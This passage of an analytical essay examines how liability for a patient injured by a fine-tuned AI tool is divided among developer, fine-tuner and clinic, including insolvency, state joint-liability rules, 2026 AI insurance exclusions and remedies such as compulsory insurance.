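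In an American state where the patient can collect the full loss from any liable firm, the licence affects how the firms then divide that loss. This example assumes that the volunteer did nothing wrong and that a court again assigns 50 percent of the fault to the fine-tuner, 30 percent to the clinic and 20 percent to the developer. If the patient collects from the developer, the developer bears only its own 200,000 after recovering the rest from the other firms. If she collects from the fine-tuner, Apache 2.0 probably prevents it from recovering the developer's 200,000, because the licence excludes the developer's liability in tort as well as contract. The fine-tuner then bears 700,000. Under the Llama or Qwen licence, the fine-tuner would bear 700,000 whichever of the two she collected from, provided the court reads the indemnity broadly and the fine-tuner can pay.

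## Splitting the loss when one of the liable firms cannot pay

So far we have assumed that every liable firm can pay its share. A fine-tuner with 20 staff may not have enough money, and well-known companies fail too, as the maker of the Character.AI app did in October. When a firm cannot pay, the other firms or the patient herself may bear the missing amount, depending on where she sues.

### How courts set each firm's share

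The simplest method divides the loss equally, so three liable firms owe 333,333 each. A court needs no further evidence, but a clinic that skipped one check then owes as much as a developer that ignored years of warnings.

A court can instead divide the loss according to how much each firm contributed to causing the harm, which was the main test under Germany's 1989 product liability act. This suits strict liability, where there may be no fault to compare, and tests of the base and fine-tuned models could help estimate those contributions. It works less well for the clinic, because none of the injury would have happened without both the model's error and the nurse's reliance on it.

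American courts mostly divide liability by comparing fault. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment (2000) combines fault with causation. Its factors are how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew, and how closely the conduct is connected to the harm. The resulting percentages are rough judgments, and another jury could easily reach different ones.

Suppose the developer ignored reports that its model confuses drug names, and a court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the fine-tuner and 20 percent to the clinic. The fine-tuner owes 300,000 but has only 50,000 and no insurance.

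### Who bears the missing 250,000

*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists seven states with full joint and several liability, including Alabama, Maryland and Massachusetts. In those states, a firm with a tiny share of the fault can owe the whole judgment, as Kennedys warns defendants in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*. Fourteen states, including Florida and Georgia, use several liability, and the other 29 mix the two.

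| Rule | Patient recovers | Developer bears | Fine-tuner bears | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 750,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Joint and several, and the court spreads the shortfall | 1,000,000 | 678,571 | 50,000 | 271,429 |
| Joint and several; she sues only the clinic, and nobody spreads the shortfall | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| The same, but a cap limits the clinic's claim on the developer to 60,000 | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 890,000 |
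| The same, but the state bars contribution | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, the court divides the missing 250,000 between the developer and the clinic in the ratio of their shares, five to two. The developer pays an extra 178,571 and the clinic an extra 71,429.

The clinic in the original case has no contract with the developer, but the fourth row assumes that it also opened its own account with the developer and accepted terms that limit claims to a year's fees. The clinic pays the patient 1,000,000, collects 60,000 from the developer and 50,000 from the fine-tuner, and bears the remaining 890,000, although it was 20 percent responsible for the loss.

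That figure is right only if the cap covers contribution claims, which is uncertain. The developer would argue that a cap on its total liability covers every claim between the two companies, especially if the clause mentions negligence. The clinic would answer that it isn't suing under the contract, because the law gives it a right to contribution from another firm that wronged the patient. American courts usually enforce a clear cap between businesses for ordinary negligence, but many refuse for gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

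Alabama is the clearest example of the last row. It generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, so the clinic could bear the whole loss. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note an exception for medical malpractice cases in which someone else's negligence was the main cause, which might help this clinic.

The states in the middle often treat financial losses differently from pain and suffering. Suppose the patient loses 800,000 in medical costs and earnings, and her pain is valued at 200,000. According to the American Medical Association's chart of medical liability laws, *State Laws Chart I* (2026), California makes each defendant liable for all of the financial loss but only its own share of the damages for pain. She could then recover up to 990,000.

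Iowa has a similar rule, but only for defendants with at least 50 percent of the fault. The developer is exactly at that threshold, so she could again recover up to 990,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the developer to the clinic, she would recover only 750,000. Lawyers on both sides would therefore have reason to argue over that point, which changes her recovery by up to 240,000.

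States in the same category can also have different rules. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer list Connecticut under several liability, but the American Medical Association chart describes a rule that spreads uncollectible damages for pain among the other defendants. Each pays no more than a share of the shortfall equal to its own percentage of fault. For every 100,000 of these damages that the fine-tuner could not pay, the developer would pay another 50,000 and the clinic another 20,000, and the patient would lose the remaining 30,000.

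Her choice of claim can also matter. If she sues in strict liability in California, firms in the same product's chain of distribution may be jointly responsible for all her damages, including those for pain. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020) notes that California courts disagree about this. If the firms are jointly responsible, she might do better to sue only the developer and the fine-tuner.

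Settling can also reduce the total she recovers. The fine-tuner will probably offer its 50,000 to get out of the case. If she accepts, some states subtract that 50,000 from her claim against the other firms, which leaves her 950,000 to collect. Others subtract the fine-tuner's whole share, which leaves 700,000. Under the second rule, accepting would cost her 250,000 even in a state with joint and several liability.

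### Why a firm with little to lose takes too little care

The shortfall also affects what the fine-tuner does before the accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. If a firm spends x on care, an accident causing a loss of L has probability p(x), so the best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm whose assets, y, are less than L can lose only y, so unless it is averse to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y and takes less care. In Shavell's example, a firm with 30,000 treats a liability of 100,000 as it would treat one of 30,000.

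In the earlier figures, the fine-tuner's evaluation costs 5,000 a year and removes one percentage point of risk. If the fine-tuner alone is strictly liable and can pay in full, the evaluation saves it 10,000. If it has only 50,000 in assets, the evaluation saves it 500. The evaluation is worth its cost to the firm only if the firm has assets of at least 500,000.

The problem is smaller under negligence because a careful firm escapes liability. Suppose the developer has tested its model, and the risk is 2 percent a year if the fine-tuner does not evaluate it. A careless fine-tuner then expects to lose 2 percent of its assets a year, while a careful one expects to lose nothing. A fine-tuner with assets of 250,000 would therefore already evaluate, but one with 50,000 still would not.

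A firm like this also tends to sell too much. If it supplies ten clinics, it creates ten times the expected harm but still has only 50,000 to lose. Bargaining doesn't help either, because a firm that will never pay for most of the harm has little reason to pay the developer to prevent it.

For the same reason, the fine-tuner has little incentive to buy insurance. If it bought 1,000,000 of cover, 95 percent of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave with the patient or the other firms.

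### What joint liability does to the firms that can pay

Joint liability gives the solvent firms a reason to supervise the one that may be unable to pay. Suppose the court assigns the same shares of liability regardless of the firms' precautions. Under several liability, the fine-tuner's evaluation costs 5,000 a year and saves the developer the same amount, so the developer gains nothing by arranging it. If the developer also has to cover part of the shortfall, the evaluation saves it 6,786 a year. The developer would then gain by paying for the evaluation, or by refusing to license its model to a fine-tuner that skips it.

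This works only if the developer can influence the fine-tuner. A developer that sells licences can ask for test results and proof of insurance, but one that gives its weights away may not know who is fine-tuning them.

The same pressure can lead firms to choose partners for their wealth. For example, a careful fine-tuner might have 50,000 and a 1 percent accident risk, while a richer one can pay its share but has a 1.3 percent risk. The developer expects to lose 6,786 a year with the careful firm and 6,500 with the richer one, and the clinic expects to lose 2,714 and 2,600 respectively. Both would choose the richer firm, although it raises the expected harm from 10,000 to 13,000. Small companies could therefore lose business even if their tools are safer.

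Joint liability can also weaken the incentives of a firm that could pay its own share of a loss but not the whole. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, summarise a model in which two companies dump waste at the same landfill and are strictly liable for any leak. If one company has no assets, joint liability makes the other responsible for the whole clean-up. A rich company then dumps less. A company that can afford only its own share may dump as freely as its insolvent neighbour, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect.

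Suppose that in the clinic case only the fine-tuner and the clinic are liable, in equal shares, and the fine-tuner has no assets. The clinic could phone patients the day after each new prescription. The calls would catch an overdose sooner rather than prevent it, reducing the loss from 1,000,000 to 800,000.

| Clinic's assets | Calls save the clinic, under several liability | Calls save the clinic, under joint liability |
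|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 600,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The clinic has 600,000 and can pay half the loss, so it benefits from making the loss smaller. Under joint liability, it goes bankrupt whether the bill is 800,000 or 1,000,000, so it has no financial reason to make the calls.

Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better at preventing harm. Their result supports making a large developer, but not a modest clinic, liable for the whole loss. The thresholds in states like Iowa don't achieve this, because they depend on a firm's fault, not its wealth.

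Kornhauser and Revesz also dispute the common belief that joint liability always moves an insolvent firm's share to its co-defendants. If a jury finds the fine-tuner liable but clears the developer and the clinic, the patient gets 50,000 under either joint or several liability. The chance of such a split verdict also affects settlements. In one of their examples, a plaintiff with a loss of 100 has a 50 percent chance of winning against each of two equally responsible, solvent defendants. If the two outcomes are independent, she has a 75 percent chance of beating at least one, so she expects 75 from a trial under joint liability, compared with 50 under several liability.

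She would find it hard to settle for that 75. If one defendant paid her 37.50 to settle, her remaining claim would be 62.50. That claim would have an expected value of 31.25, so settling would leave her 6.25 worse off. Joint liability therefore discourages settlement when the outcomes are independent and a trial costs little, but it can encourage settlement when both defendants will win or lose together. The claims against the developer and the fine-tuner would often depend on the same flaw, while the claim against the clinic depends mainly on what its staff did.

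### AI exclusions and the cover still on sale in 2026

Insurance could solve much of this problem, because the insurer would pay what the fine-tuner cannot. But in 2026 many American insurers were withdrawing from AI risks. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because they did not exclude them, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI".

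In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms used in most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury "arising out of" a trained model that can create content or responses. The clinic's tool fits that description, and the exclusion would apply even if AI played only a small part in the accident.

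Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reports that by the end of July, Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, had found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings, 2,369 of them in force. A year earlier there had been none. The count is of filings, not policies, so it doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so.

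Some insurers have gone further than the standard form. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the clinic could lose its cover if a patient merely mentions the tool in her complaint. If she wants the clinic's insurer to pay, she has a reason to describe the accident as a nurse's mistake, but that is difficult to do while suing the fine-tuner over the same tool.

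These general liability forms probably matter more to the fine-tuner than to the clinic. A clinic normally relies on its malpractice policy when a patient is injured, and would lose that coverage only if the policy had a similar exclusion. A software company's professional policy often excludes bodily injury, so its general policy may be the only one that would have paid.

The most detailed account of the insurance market is Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies. Allen argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI use in the United States and that they regulate mostly by refusing to cover it.

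Part of the reason is that insurers depend on accidents happening independently. If one clinic burns down, the others usually don't. A flaw in a popular base model could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer with many customers using that model would have to pay them all. Insurers also cannot easily see how a customer uses AI, so the riskiest firms may be the most eager to buy cover.

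Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes cover look scarcer than it is, because a risk needs cover under only one policy to be insurable. The table lists cover for bodily injury as still available under product and general liability policies, but it dates from October 2025, before the new standard exclusion took effect.

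Some companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. Armilla covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million if the customer passes quarterly third-party tests. These limits far exceed the patient's loss, though a buyer would have to check that the policy covers bodily injury. The same limits are much too small for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement.

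Firms that rely on someone else's model can find it harder to get insurance. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover a clinic that uses a hosted tool.

Allen fears that many businesses will avoid activities they cannot insure. That is plausible for clinics, which often need insurance to practise. But in Shavell's model, a fine-tuner with 50,000 in assets can carry on without insurance because it has so little to lose. Insurance exclusions might therefore drive out cautious firms and leave careless ones in business, which would be worse for patients than a general slowdown.

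Some doubt that the insurance gap will last. Allen cites the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May that concerns about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already cover some claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. In October the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

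Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. He wants a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate how often losses occur. He also wants a federal scheme to cover catastrophic losses above what the industry can pay, and recommends licensing private bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored his analysis. The database has the broadest support. Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer, want regulators to collect such data.

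### Four ways to make sure somebody can pay

Lawmakers could require insurance or minimum capital, make another firm liable in place of one that cannot pay, or require foreign developers to have a local agent.

| Remedy | Does the patient get paid? | Does the weak firm take more care? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the policy's limit | Only if the insurer can check its precautions | Insurers may not sell the cover |
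| Minimum capital | Yes, if the money is still there | Yes | Keeps out small firms, including careful ones |
| Stand-in liability | Yes, if the stand-in can pay | Only if the stand-in can influence it | Can burden a firm that did nothing wrong |
| Local agent | Only if the agent is liable and has money | A little, by making lawsuits easier | May be no more than an address |

Under compulsory insurance, a firm pays for the risk it creates through the premium it is charged. Suppose the fine-tuner must insure the full loss and the developer has tested its model. An insurer that can check whether the fine-tuner has run an evaluation would charge about 20,000 a year without one and 10,000 with one, before adding its own costs. The fine-tuner would then spend 5,000 on the evaluation to save 10,000 on its premium.

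If the insurer cannot check whether a firm has evaluated its tool, compulsory insurance can make the firm less careful. A fine-tuner with assets of 600,000 and no insurance would evaluate its tool, because doing so saves it 6,000. Once it has full insurance at a fixed premium, the evaluation saves it nothing. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. But checking is often possible. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, and car insurers already use safety training and devices that monitor driving.

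*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, as nuclear operators must. Allen objects that America has roughly a hundred reactors in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This objection is weaker if the requirement applies only to a few large developers, or to a licensed field such as medicine. A bigger difficulty is that as long as insurers exclude AI, requiring cover would amount to a ban, because nobody would sell it.

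A minimum capital rule doesn't depend on insurers. If the fine-tuner had to hold 1,000,000, it would have the same reason to take care as any other solvent firm. But the rule would also exclude a careful start-up that could easily cover its tool's expected harm of 10,000 a year but not the much larger cost of an actual accident. The firm can also spend or lose the capital before the patient sues, and secured lenders may be paid first unless the law puts injured people ahead of them.

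The AI LEAD Act would make a clinic liable in its supplier's place when the supplier is insolvent or out of reach. This stand-in liability relies on the existing assets of another firm. Shavell argued that it reduces risk to the extent that the stand-in has assets at stake and can control the firm that causes the harm. A developer that licenses its model often meets both conditions, so it would be a better stand-in for a bankrupt fine-tuner than the clinic would. The clinic can choose another supplier or ask for proof of insurance, but it cannot make the fine-tuner run tests.

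The patient may be unable to collect from a foreign developer even if it has plenty of money. If she wins in an American court, she may need a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment, and that court could refuse. A local agent who only receives legal papers makes it easier to start the lawsuit but not to collect the money. The EU's product liability rules go further and make a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable itself, though a representative with no assets would be little use to her. Lawmakers could require the agent to hold insurance or a bond large enough to cover likely claims. That would work for a developer that wants to sell to clinics, but one that only publishes free model weights abroad could ignore the requirement.
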